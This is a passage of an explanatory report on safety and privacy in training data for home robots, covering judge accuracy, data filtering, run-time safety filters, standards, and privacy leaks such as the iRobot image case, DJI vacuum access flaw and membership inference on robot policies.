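Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on real recordings of people walking around a mobile robot. It distinguished safe moments from near-collisions in 52% of clips, about as well as guessing. Newer models may do better, and so might a judge that watches a whole episode and can compare the start with the end. Such a judge could spot a broken glass more easily than a brief touch. Even the expert struggled when no camera showed the robot's whole body, so some contacts may be impossible for any judge to see.

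Success labels can also be wrong. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, studied simulated episodes that a basic automatic check had marked as successful. Of these episodes, the label was false in 48% of those where two arms had to pass a cube between them and 32% of those where they had to put a peg into a socket. Bedi then trained detectors to find these errors, using either joint movements or the final camera image.

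| Task | False successes found from joint movements | Found from the final image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

The joint-based detector for the peg task also rejected 19% of the real successes. It relied on tiny differences in joint speed, some around one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensor noise would hide. The image-based detector's task was also easy, because the object could be found by its colour. Bedi treats the joint-based results as upper bounds for real robots, and the image-based results are probably upper bounds too.

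Failed tasks are also easier to detect than tasks completed dangerously. The final image shows whether the peg is in its socket, but not whether the arm passed two centimetres from someone's eye on the way. Larger models can miss even failed tasks. Wan and colleagues describe a study in which leading vision-language models labelled a failed attempt to open a drawer as a success.

### What a good detector would find in 100,000 episodes

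Suppose a developer has a much better detector than any of these. The dataset has 100,000 episodes, and 0.5% of them, or 500, are unsafe. The detector finds 90% of the unsafe episodes and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,500 safe ones:

$$0.90 \times 500 = 450 \qquad\qquad 0.05 \times 99{,}500 = 4{,}975$$

The filter flags 5,425 episodes, of which 450 are unsafe, and misses another 50 unsafe episodes. Only about one flag in twelve is correct, because safe episodes outnumber unsafe ones by 199 to 1. If unsafe episodes were ten times rarer, about one flag in 112 would be correct.

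The detector is still useful. If the developer deletes every episode it flags, 94,575 episodes remain and 50 of them are unsafe, so the unsafe share falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%. This also removes 5% of the safe data. A person could instead review the flagged episodes and keep the safe ones. At a minute per episode, this would take about 90 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours to review the whole dataset.

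Deletion does much more harm if the false alarms are concentrated in episodes with people. Suppose the dataset includes the 1,000 encounters from the earlier example, 300 of which are close passes, and the detector flags 90% of the close passes and 70% of the careful encounters. The 70% is roughly the rate at which GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised false alarms on near misses. The totals for the whole dataset can still be exactly the same as above.

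| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Close passes | 300 | 30 |
| Careful encounters | 700 | 210 |
| Share of encounters that are too close | 30% | 12.5% |

The remaining encounters are safer on average, but the policy has lost 70% of its examples of careful work near people. If it copied the rest exactly, it would still pass too close in one of every eight encounters. It might also learn less about people, like the policies trained in empty rooms.

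The missed episodes may also have something in common. Wan and colleagues argue that a judge's errors average out over the dataset when developers use it only to select data. This is reasonable for random errors, but if a judge regularly misses contact with furniture, as Wang and colleagues' results suggest, the remaining data will contain many consistent examples of robots bumping into furniture. A developer can look for such patterns by having a person check a random sample of the episodes the detector did not flag.

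### Delete bad episodes or keep them with labels?

The best evidence for deleting unsafe episodes is the *OopsieVerse* experiment, in which the policy trained only on low-damage demonstrations behaved unsafely far less often. Deletion also works with any training method. But it removes everything else in the episode, which might include a good recovery after the mistake. With labels for every step, a developer could cut the mistake and keep the recovery.

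Developers can instead keep bad episodes and label them, as π0.7's developers did. To test how much the quality labels helped, Ai and colleagues sorted human demonstrations of folding by neatness and speed. They then trained eight versions of π0.7, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and on all of it. Adding lower-quality data could make the policy worse without labels, but with them the policy kept improving as the dataset grew.

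The same approach might work for safety, with a label such as "came within 10 centimetres of a person", but nobody appears to have published an experiment testing this. Unlike deleting the unsafe recordings, labelling them would also teach the policy how to produce the unsafe movement. The robot could then make that movement and hurt someone if the label were set wrongly or had less effect in an unfamiliar room.

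Developers can also keep the dangerous scene and change the action that goes with it. In *ROBOSHACKLES*, software edited hazards into real images from DROID, for example by replacing a mug in the gripper with a knife and putting an open hand where the mug was meant to go. A video model then generated what might happen next, and people discarded implausible results. This produced thousands of dangerous scenes without putting anyone at risk.

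The team trained a policy called WoG on 6,000 of these scenes and 6,000 ordinary DROID demonstrations. In the dangerous scenes, they replaced the recorded movement with "do nothing". The share of unsafe responses in 1,200 new dangerous scenes fell from 98.92% to 9.67%. After training, it ranged from 0.5% in scenes with a knife near a hand to 18% in scenes where an object could fall off an edge.

These figures again measure how often the policy moved, rather than how often it would have hurt someone. A response counted as unsafe if any of six movement values exceeded 0.01 at any predicted step. A robot would therefore be marked unsafe for pulling the knife away from the hand, and would get a perfect score if it were switched off. The fall to 9.67% shows that the policy learned not to move in scenes like these. That is still an achievement, because the retrained policy could also do ordinary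 tasks.

But the policy may have learned to stop when an image looked edited, rather than when it showed danger, because every dangerous training scene had been edited by software and every safe one was an original recording. This would be another case of causal confusion. The published tests don't rule it out, because all the dangerous test scenes came from the same editing process. A test with harmless edits, such as replacing the mug with a sponge, would help show which the policy had learned.

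By making robots stay still more often, the safety training also lowered WoG's success rate in one set of simulated tasks from 73.7% to 64.1%. The paper gives inconsistent results for another robot, with a drop from 46.9% to 43.8% in the main text but a rise to 49.0% in the appendix. Staying still can also be unsafe. A robot that is already pouring boiling water needs to tilt the kettle back, and the team plans to collect examples of robots resolving hazards in this way.

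Teaching a robot to do nothing also requires accurate labels. If the developer with 100,000 episodes changed the action in all 5,425 flagged episodes to "do nothing", 92% of those changes would teach the robot to freeze during safe work. Many of those episodes would include people nearby, so the robot might learn to stop whenever someone walked in. That would annoy customers and could make them less willing to leave the safety features on.

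When nobody is near the robot, developers can therefore delete every flagged episode with little loss. When someone is within reach, a reviewer should check the flag before the developer deletes or relabels the episode. In the example, 760 of the 1,000 encounters are flagged, and reviewing them at a minute each would take about 13 hours.

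## Can safeguards at run time make up for flaws in the data?

Even careful filtering leaves some unsafe episodes in the training data, and policies also make mistakes that nobody demonstrated. Developers can add safeguards that work at run time, whatever the policy has learned. A light, padded arm with weak motors can't hit anyone very hard. A speed limit gives people time to move away, and halving an arm's speed cuts the energy of its movement to a quarter. A safety filter is a separate program that checks each proposed movement and changes or blocks it if it looks dangerous. It can stop a bad movement even when developers don't know which recording caused it.

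Safeguards at run time are a strong argument for worrying less about the data. Engineers can test a simple safeguard much more thoroughly than a large neural network, and it can stay in place when the developer updates the policy.

### Limits on force, speed and distance

Factories already use such limits. ISO/TS 15066, a specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016), sets out the main rules for industrial robots that share space with people. Two of its methods are the most relevant to homes.

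Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle. Control Design's *ISO/TS 15066:2016 takes a step closer to human-robot interaction* explains that the specification includes data on pain thresholds for setting the limits. These limits work best for blunt contact. A push of 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water, is mild from a flat pad of 4 square centimetres, but the same push through a knife tip of 1 square millimetre produces 400 times the pressure.

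Speed and separation monitoring tries to prevent contact. The robot must slow down or stop before a person comes closer than a protective distance, for which Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Sₕ is how far the person can move before the robot stops. Sᵣ is how far the robot travels before it reacts, and Sₛ is how far it travels while braking. C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

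Suppose an arm moves towards someone at 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, it assumes 1.6 metres per second, so the person could move 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres (Sₕ) before the arm stops. The arm moves 0.05 metres while reacting (Sᵣ) and, with steady braking, 0.075 metres while stopping (Sₛ). If C is negligible and the measurement errors add 0.16 metres, the required separation is about 0.93 metres.

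Most of that distance comes from the person's movement. If the arm moved at half the speed and stopped in half the time, it would still need about 0.60 metres. HABIT's partners worked at the same table as the robot, so an arm that followed this rule would probably have spent much of each task standing still.

One safeguard is to slow the robot near people instead of stopping it. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, built a system that uses cameras and neural networks to locate a person, then lowers a robot arm's speed until any contact would stay within the force and pressure limits for the nearest body part. Processing delays added as much as 1.4 metres to the required distance, and in some poses a network failed to detect the person at all. The networks had learned from collections of labelled photographs, so this safeguard has a training-data problem too.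 The study involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller do not present the system as ready for use.

### Which standards apply at home?

ISO/TS 15066 does not apply to home robots, although ISO notes that the specification's principles can be useful elsewhere. The specification's content is now part of ISO 10218, the revised standard for industrial robots, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

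ISO 13482, the standard for personal robots, dates from 2014. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. The new edition may already be out, since the testing company Intertek has since advertised a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The update addresses hazard identification and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, argues in the article that this is a problem.

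Humanoids are harder to stop safely, because a robot that balances on two legs may fall over if someone cuts its power. ISO's draft standard for such machines, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, excludes homes and was still at the committee stage in June 2026. Work on it began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*.

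China approved its first six national standards for humanoid robots in October 2026, and they take effect on 1 April 2027. According to 家电网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026), they cover the robots' structure, functions, performance and testing in simulation.

Companies are releasing robots with run-time safeguards before the international standard is ready. In September 2026, Agility Robotics launched Digit 5, a humanoid that stops or sits down to avoid hitting people nearby. Its earlier models had to work behind barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) also reports that legged robots remain riskier near people than wheeled ones.

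### How a safety filter works

Suppose a gripper is moving straight towards a glass of water, and the developer wants it to stay at least 10 centimetres away. A common type of filter, based on a formula called a control barrier function, limits how fast the gap can close:

$$v \le \alpha\,(d - 0.10)$$

Here d is the distance in metres, v is the speed at which the gap is closing, and α is a number the developer chooses. A higher α lets the robot brake later. The table shows what happens if α is 2 per second and the policy keeps commanding 0.5 metres per second.

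| Distance to the glass | Fastest approach allowed | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 0.8 m/s | Moves at 0.5 m/s, as the policy proposed |
| 30 cm | 0.4 m/s | Slows to 0.4 m/s |
| 15 cm | 0.1 m/s | Slows to 0.1 m/s |
| 10 cm | 0 m/s | Stops |

A moving obstacle can force the arm to retreat. When a hand is 15 centimetres away, the gap is allowed to close at no more than 0.1 metres per second, so if the hand approaches at 0.3 metres per second, the arm must back away at 0.2.

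In three dimensions, a filter such as the one that Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, describe repeats these steps about 20 times a second:

1. The policy proposes a movement.
2. A camera system locates the obstacles and represents each one, and the gripper, as an ellipsoid.
3. The filter calculates how quickly the movement would close each gap.
4. If every gap stays within its limit, the robot carries out the movement unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest movement that respects the limits.
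5. If no such movement exists, the robot makes an emergency stop.

A filter can prevent collisions only with obstacles it has located. Many filters map the obstacles once, at the start of a task, because the vision-language models that identify them are too slow to run continuously. Park and colleagues tested π0.5 in simulation with an obstacle that moved into the way for 1.5 seconds. Across four groups of tasks, the policy hit something in 49% to 90% of episodes without a filter. A filter that mapped the scene once clearly reduced collisions in only one group. A filter that updated the positions at every step cut the collision rate to between 14% and 34%, which is still far too high for a robot near a child. It also prevented collisions only for the gripper, so the robot's elbow could still hit someone.

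A filter must also identify the object the robot is supposed to touch, or it would block every grasp. Park and colleagues infer the target from the policy's "attention", internal values that show which parts of the image the policy is using most. This is fast, but it makes the filter depend on the policy it is checking. If the policy has learned a false cue and steers the robot toward the wrong object, the filter might stop treating that object as an obstacle.

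### After the filter steps in

*Intervention-Robust VLA*, published in November 2026, tested how a working filter affects the task. A real robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path. The team trained π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 on 200 demonstrations per task. The ordinary demonstrations included obstacles, but not in the arm's way.

Both policies hit the obstacle in every trial without a filter and in none with one. But with the filter, π0.5 finished each task only once in 20 trials, compared with 30% and 45% of trials without it.

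The filter had pushed the arm off the demonstrated path, into positions that no demonstration covered. Small errors cause similar drift in behaviour cloning, but a filter can move the arm far off course in one detour.

The team then replaced 150 of the 200 demonstrations with more varied ones. In one version, operators took curved paths or passed to the left or right with nothing in the way. In the other, they steered around an obstacle in several different ways. The table shows how often the robot finished without a collision. Each figure is based on 20 trials with the filter on.

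| Demonstrations | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, nothing in the way | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Several ways around an obstacle | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Operators could therefore get most of the benefit without staging any hazards. Some of the benefit also carried over between tasks. After training on 100 demonstrations of avoiding obstacles in the sponge task and 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task, π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of trials.

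π0.5 still needed the filter after training on varied data. Without it, the model avoided collisions in 80% of sponge trials after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on ways around an obstacle. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

These results weaken the case for ignoring the data. A filter can prevent the collision but may leave the robot unable to do its job, which might tempt a customer to switch the filter off. Some data-cleaning methods could make this worse. A method that favours predictable movements, for example, might discard the unusual paths that help a robot recover after a detour. The experiment used stationary objects, so it doesn't show whether the same approach works around people.

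### Noticing danger and choosing a safer movement

A robot that avoids obstacles can still tilt a full cup or press too hard. To guard against these dangers, a developer can have the policy propose several movements and a second model pick the safest. Bolla (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, tested this in simulation with 16 proposals at a time.

Bolla first used the simulator itself as a perfect predictor of what the proposals would do. On a set of longer tasks, the share of π0.5's episodes without a safety violation rose from 70.5% to 94.0%, while task success fell from 88% to 83%.

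A real kitchen has no such predictor, so Bolla trained six critic models to estimate the danger. Bolla scored each critic by how often it rated a randomly chosen dangerous case as riskier than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. The critics scored between 0.778 and 0.864 across many different situations, but the five that could see the proposals scored only 0.551 to 0.560 when ranking proposals for the same moment.

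The sixth critic was not given the proposed movement, yet it scored 0.864 across situations, as well as any other. The critics had mostly learned to recognise dangerous situations, such as a gripper close to a glass, rather than which movement would knock the glass over. A developer who looked only at the higher scores could easily mistake a critic that is good at detecting dangerous situations for one that is good at filtering out dangerous movements.

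The critics' own training data may be part of the cause. Only 1,641 of their 46,202 training decisions included both safe and unsafe proposals, and a critic can learn to choose between the two only from such decisions. Giving these decisions more weight did not measurably help, though adding more distinct ones might.

In more than 40% of cases where π0.5's first proposal was unsafe, even 64 proposals included no safe one. The system then tried a ready-made movement, such as lifting the arm. Trying such a movement whenever the first proposal looked dangerous, without ranking other proposals, gave most of the safety benefit.

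This supports the case for simple safeguards, but only if the robot can predict danger accurately. In Bolla's tests, position errors of about 3 millimetres removed 70% of the benefit on one set of tasks and 34% on another. Bolla mostly used the strict safety rules of SafeVLA-Bench, and avoiding a person should require less precision than those rules do. The perfect predictor was also too slow, taking 5 to 8 seconds to respond to a predicted danger when the robot needed a decision every quarter of a second.

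### Rules in plain language

Households differ, so it would help if residents could tell the filter what to protect. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a filter that accepts rules such as "avoid the wine bottle". A critic estimates whether the proposed movement will lead to a violation. If it predicts one, the filter looks for the most similar movement that the critic rates as safe.

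In 50 simulated scenes where a robot had to move a block, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46%, but the robot's success rate fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, collisions fell only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped away dropped from 62% to 6%. Giving the filter exact object positions helped, but the robot still collided in nearly half of the scenes in both tasks.

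The filter did respond to the wording. In a separate test with the block-moving robot, it let the arm touch an unnamed object in 74% of runs and the named one in 26%. When the named object was not in the filter's training data, the arm touched it in 52% of runs. A resident who names a new vase could therefore get much less protection than one who names an object from the training data.

### Hazards without a collision

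Tabbara and colleagues list several hazards that a distance limit can't capture, including spilling a liquid, placing something heavy on a fragile surface and leaving a container unstable. Distance measures such as HARP-Bench's also miss harm that happens after the robot has moved away. The household examples in the table are all inferred from how these safeguards work.

| Hazard | Why the usual limits allow it | What a safeguard would have to know |
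|---|---|---|
| Handing a hot pan to a child | The movement is slow and gentle, and a handover has to bring the hand close | The pan's temperature and who is taking it |
| Putting medicine where a toddler can reach it | The robot hits nothing, and nobody is nearby | What the packet contains and who lives in the home |
| Wiping a salad board with a cloth used on raw chicken | The contact is part of the task | What the cloth touched earlier |

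The developer could add a temperature sensor and a hand-written rule that the robot must never offer anything hotter than 45°C. The robot would also need a safe way to put the pan down, since stopping while holding it in front of the child could be just as dangerous.

Misplaced medicine is harder to catch, because the software has to recognise it in an unlabelled pill organiser as well as in its original box. It needs examples of medicines in real homes, with labels for safe and unsafe places to keep them. A label that only records success would not help, since a recording of a robot putting pills in a low drawer could be marked "tidied". A remote operator who noticed the mistake could take over, but the harm might come hours later, when nobody is watching through the robot's cameras.

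## What do the recordings reveal, and who has seen them?

A robot needs recordings of medicine in real homes to learn where medicine belongs. Anyone who watches those recordings can also learn that somebody in the home takes the medicine, and often what it treats. A household may be happy for a robot to learn from its kitchen but not want a contractor on another continent to read its medicine labels.

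### More than faces

According to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in AI systems with bodies, robots collect images, sound, depth maps, laser scans, touch and force readings, movement paths, people's gestures and the layout of the home. Much of the private content can be seen or heard directly. A camera crossing a kitchen can film a bank letter, an open laptop or a child's timetable on the fridge, and a microphone can pick up an argument in the next room. The HubEgo-100K footage was edited before release, evidently because its makers expected it to contain such things.

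Other facts become clear only across many recordings. If a family sets its cleaning robot to start at nine every weekday because everyone has left by then, a month of start times shows when the home is empty, even without pictures.

Wrist cameras may record private details even though they point at the robot's hand. With the same lens, a pill bottle 20 centimetres away looks ten times as wide as one 2 metres away, so the wrist camera may be the only camera that can read the label. It can also film the room behind the bottle, especially through an ultrawide lens like the one on the UMI-Live grippers. These points are inferred from geometry, and it would take a test on real wrist footage to show how much of a home someone could piece together.

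Researchers have tested some other sensors. *SoK*, a review by Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) of 96 papers on the security and privacy of robots, describes an attack called LidarPhone that turns a robot vacuum's laser scanner into a microphone. Sound makes nearby objects vibrate slightly, which changes the laser light they reflect. The attackers could use the raw brightness readings to work out spoken digits and what media was playing. A vacuum without a microphone can therefore pick up some of what people say.

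In another attack that Gong and colleagues describe, a smartphone near a robot recorded the sound of its movements, and software reconstructed the robot's sequence of tasks from the recording. If sound is enough to do this, a log of exact joint positions probably is too. In a home, such a log could show that the robot opens the same low cupboard every evening at eight, though not whether the cupboard holds medicine or food.

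A developer might try to avoid these problems by having the robot send only what a task requires, such as a map of obstacles instead of photographs. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) tested this idea, mainly in simulated homes. Removing the obviously private fields did not stop an attacker from inferring things about the home from the remaining data. Versions of the data that were equally useful for the task could reveal different amounts, and the more abstract version did not always reveal less. Which version revealed the least could change when the attacker used more of the available data, so a developer who tests against one weak attack might choose the wrong version.

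### From the kitchen to a public dataset

Suppose a robot clears a table with a prescription on it, and the developer uses the recording for training. More people can see the prescription at each step. The entries in the second column of the table are partly inferred from how developers work.

| Step | Who can see the prescription | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A remote operator | Weave's remote specialists |
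| Storage | The developer's staff with access, and anyone who gets past the server's checks | The DJI case below |
| Annotation | Contractors, the firm that hires them, and any company whose AI model writes the labels | iRobot's images; the RDT2 recordings |
| Training | Engineers who prepare the data or look into failures | Ordinary practice |
| Release | Anyone who downloads the dataset | DROID |

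Before a dataset is released, annotation is the step that shows the recordings to the most outsiders, because someone has to look at the images to label them. Using software instead reduces the number of people who see the images but can send them to another company. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which described some of the RDT2 recordings, normally runs on Google's computers, so images from the homes were presumably sent there.

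Developers can use federated learning to keep recordings out of central storage. Each home's computer trains a copy of the policy on its own recordings and sends back only the changes to the policy's parameters. Gong and colleagues list FedVLA, a system that does this for vision-language-action models (VLAs).

The parameter changes a robot shares can reveal its recordings. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter to fit the data better, so it depends closely on the data. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rebuilt whole sequences of private observations and actions from the gradients that a simulated household's robot might share. The attacker was a server that followed the training protocol but examined what it received. Once trained, the attack took milliseconds per sequence. Sequences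 were much easier to reconstruct than isolated images because consecutive moments in a robot's day look alike. Deleting small values from each gradient or rounding it slightly left much of the leak in place.

The attack worked on a particular family of reinforcement learning algorithms, so it may work less well on a large VLA that learns by behaviour cloning. It also requires gradients from an individual robot, so a system that combined updates from many homes before the server could read them would be harder to attack. According to the paper, though, such protections can require too much computing for a robot that trains as it works.

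Releasing recordings is the hardest step to undo. Several other teams already have copies of the DROID dataset, so if someone who appears in it asked for an episode to be removed, Khazatsky and colleagues could delete it from their server but not from the other teams' copies.

### iRobot's test homes

The best-documented leak happened during annotation. In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela were labelling objects in pictures of home interiors so that iRobot's Roomba vacuums could learn to recognise obstacles. Some of the pictures showed people's faces. The workers shared at least 15 images in social media groups where they discussed their work, including one of a child and one of a woman on the toilet. MIT Technology Review obtained screenshots and broke the story in December 2022. Its follow-up, *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), gave the testers'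 side.

iRobot had collected these images for training. In Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*, the reporter Eileen Guo traces their path from testers' homes to iRobot's servers, then to the labelling company Scale AI, and finally to its gig workers. Nobody had to break into a robot or a server. iRobot supplied the images on purpose, and people whose job was to look at them passed them on.

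iRobot's chief executive at the time, Colin Angle, responded that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and that no customer data was involved. Angle also argued that the company had to make such images available to train its object recognition. That is a fair defence of having people label chairs and cables, but it does not explain why the labellers needed to see anyone's face.

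Shortly after the reporters asked about the images, iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI. The company said it had notified the people in the 15 images, but it did not answer when MIT Technology Review asked whether it would notify other participants. Nearly a dozen of them came forward after the first article. One, an IT worker at a bank, had understood that people would tag the videos but objected to a system that let a contractor export them. Blocking downloads would help, though an annotator could still photograph the screen.

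The 15 images are only the ones that reached the reporters, so they are little help in estimating how often this happens. The reporters' interviews with annotators and researchers suggested that others had probably ended up online too.

### Ecovacs' customers and testers

Ecovacs, a Chinese maker of robot vacuums and lawn mowers, gathers training images from paying customers too. The company says in *Can Robot Vacuum Cameras Be Hacked?* (2023) that its vacuums sometimes collect videos and images for research and development, but only if customers agree, either when they contact support or when they join its "product improvement plan".

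*What your robot vacuum knows about you*, by the Australian consumer group CHOICE, describes one way a vacuum's photograph can end up in front of a person. When an Ecovacs vacuum meets an object it can't identify, it takes a picture and asks the user for permission to share it. If the company's AI can't identify the object either, employees of Ecovacs' affiliates in China look at the picture. The pictures they see therefore show unusual objects, which might well include a medical device but are unlikely to include a table leg.

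People who test unreleased products give up more privacy. Ecovacs' *New Product Testing Program and Privacy Protection Statement* says the company collects the layout of the home, stores test data in China and keeps it for a year after the test. Outside firms help collect the data.

The robots have also had security flaws. On a 2023 page, Ecovacs cites the picture of the woman on the toilet as an example of what worries customers, and says its own vacuums encrypt all the data they gather. Encryption protects a video from someone who intercepts it on the way, but not from someone who controls the robot that films it. Paganini (2024), in *Hackers can take over Ecovacs home robots to spy on their owners*, reported that two security researchers had explained at the Def Con hacking conference how to take control of Ecovacs robots. GCVE, a public database of security flaws, confirms that an attacker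 within Bluetooth range, or with the right network access, could take complete control of some robots. Some of the flaws gave access to the camera and microphone. The database also lists software versions that fix them.

Two South Korean agencies later tested six popular robot vacuums, according to ChannelNews' *Robot Vacuums With Cameras Found Vulnerable to Hacking*. They found that outsiders could access pictures taken during cleaning by Ecovacs' Deebot X8 Pro Omni and a Narwal model without any identity check. On a Dreame model, a hacker could switch on the camera remotely.

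Ecovacs collected home images for training and sold devices that attackers could get into. These tests show weaknesses in the robots but are not evidence that anyone stole pictures from the company's training collection.

### Nearly 7,000 DJI vacuums

In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted the security token, a piece of data that proves a user owns a particular device. The servers accepted it as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

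Azdoufal could watch live video from strangers' homes, turn on the microphones and put together floor plans. TechSpot adds that he could see where the devices were. A burglar with the same access could have found an address, learned the layout and checked whether anyone was in. Azdoufal reported the fault to the technology site The Verge instead of exploiting it, but someone else may have found it first.

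DJI's Romo robot vacuums had faulty controls on who could see their data, and better encryption on the way to the server would not have helped. TechRadar's *Tinkerer accidentally gets access to thousands of DJI Romo robot vacuums* reports that the encryption of communications was intact but the stored data was unprotected. DJI was still patching the problem when the news broke, according to TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo*. The company then issued a fix, according to *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

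This case involved insecure devices and servers, and the published accounts don't link it to training. It matters for training data because a robot that learns from its work has to send its recordings somewhere. A stranger watching a live feed sees only what happens from then on, but if the developer also keeps months of video for training, the same fault could expose all of it at once.

### Can someone get a recording back out of a trained robot?

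A trained policy stores numbers rather than videos, but those numbers may still preserve details of the recordings used to train it. Researchers look for two kinds of leak. In extraction, an attacker gets a model to reproduce part of its training data. In membership inference, the attacker already has a recording and finds out whether the developer trained on it.

There seems to be no published case of anyone extracting a home recording from a robot policy. Membership inference does work, at least in simulation. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, split each of four LIBERO task sets in half, fine-tuned VLAs on one half and held back the other. They then gave each policy the image and instruction from one moment of a recording and compared its predicted movement with the recorded one:

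$$s = -\sum_{j} \left|\hat a_j - a_j\right|$$

Here a is the recorded movement, â is the policy's prediction, and j indexes the numbers that make up a movement. A score s close to zero means the policy nearly reproduced what the demonstrator did, which suggests it trained on that moment. Averaging the scores over a whole episode gives a stronger test.

A third test needs no record of the demonstrator's movements. It measures how smoothly the policy's predictions follow one another through the episode, since a policy may be steadier on recordings it has trained on. The table gives results averaged over the four task sets. Each figure is the chance that the test scores a random training example above a random held-back one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

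| Test | OpenVLA | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement error at one moment | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Movement error over a whole episode | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Smoothness over a whole episode | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Someone with a complete recording can tell almost perfectly whether any of the three policies tested was trained on it. Peng and colleagues also emphasise that movements alone can reveal whether a policy was trained on a recording, but their smoothness test worked well only on OpenVLA, the oldest of the three. It was not much better than guessing on the other two.

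All the tests require the images from the recording and a way to feed them to the policy. An attacker who has the images has already seen inside the home, so the test usually adds little harm. It could add more if being in the training data is sensitive, for example if the policy was trained only on recordings from patients' homes. A family that asked a company to delete its recordings, but kept copies, could also use such a test to check whether a later policy was still trained on them.

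The near-perfect scores probably overstate the risk for the largest home datasets. For one task set, OpenVLA trained on 3.2 million examples (25,000 steps of 128) drawn from 216 episodes. If an episode has about 150 moments, the model trained on each moment roughly 100 times. A developer with 100,000 hours of video may train on it only a few times. Peng and colleagues note that membership is harder to detect in language models trained that way, but they did not test robot policies at that scale.

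Fine-tuning a robot for one household is much more like the experiment, because the developer or customer might record 50 or 200 demonstrations in a single kitchen and train on them repeatedly. Stopping training early would not prevent the leak. On one task set, the single-moment test scored 0.50 before fine-tuning and 0.80 after 1,000 steps, when OpenVLA completed only 60% of its tasks. The score was above 0.9 by the time OpenVLA completed about 70%.

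Peng and colleagues tried five defences, and the best compromise was to switch off random parts of the network while the robot ran. This lowered the score to 0.72 and left task success at 67%. Adding noise to the movements or rounding them also hid the training data, but the robot then failed many more tasks, because it needs the same fine detail that the attacker uses.

A policy tuned to one person can reveal that person's habits even to someone who never sees the recordings. Gong and colleagues describe work showing that anyone with access to such a policy can run it and infer the user's preferences from what the robot does. If a family resells its robot without erasing the policy, the buyer could learn where the family kept its valuables by asking the robot to put some away. The same researchers proposed a policy that is personalised only when it receives the user's secret key, and otherwise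 acts like the general version.

None of these attacks produces a picture, because a policy outputs movements. Video models are a more likely source of leaked images. The *ROBOSHACKLES* team used one to create its dangerous scenes, and a developer could train such a model on recordings from homes. Some image generators have reproduced pictures from their training data. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) examines whether video models do the same, building on Carlini and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

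Extracting training data could be easier or harder with a robot's video model than with an ordinary image generator. An attacker can prompt an image generator with the caption of a picture it may have memorised. A robot's video model often starts from an image of the scene, so the attacker might first need a photograph of the home. But robot datasets are repetitive, which makes memorisation more likely. In DROID, for example, the same furniture appears in episode after episode from one scene. A researcher could test for memorisation by giving the model a single frame from a home in its training data and checking whether it generates the rest of the real room or just a plausible one.

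## Who has agreed to be recorded, and what protects everyone else?

A family can refuse to have its kitchen recorded for robot training, but a babysitter or visiting grandparent often has no say, because the person who agrees is usually whoever owns the home, books the service or wears the camera. Companies now offer households several deals that involve recording. The last column of the table is mostly inferred from where the cameras point.

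| Bargain | Who agrees | What they get | Who else the cameras can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming one's own chores | The person wearing the camera | About $2 an hour in Chennai, $40 in Los Angeles | Family, housemates, guests |
| Free home repairs | The homeowner | The repair | Family, tenants, guests |
| Cleaning by a remotely steered robot | The customer who books | An hour's cleaning for $30 | Anyone at home during the visit |
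| The NEO home robot | The buyer | A robot, for $20,000 or $499 a month | Anyone who enters the home while the robot is there |

### Paid to film the chores

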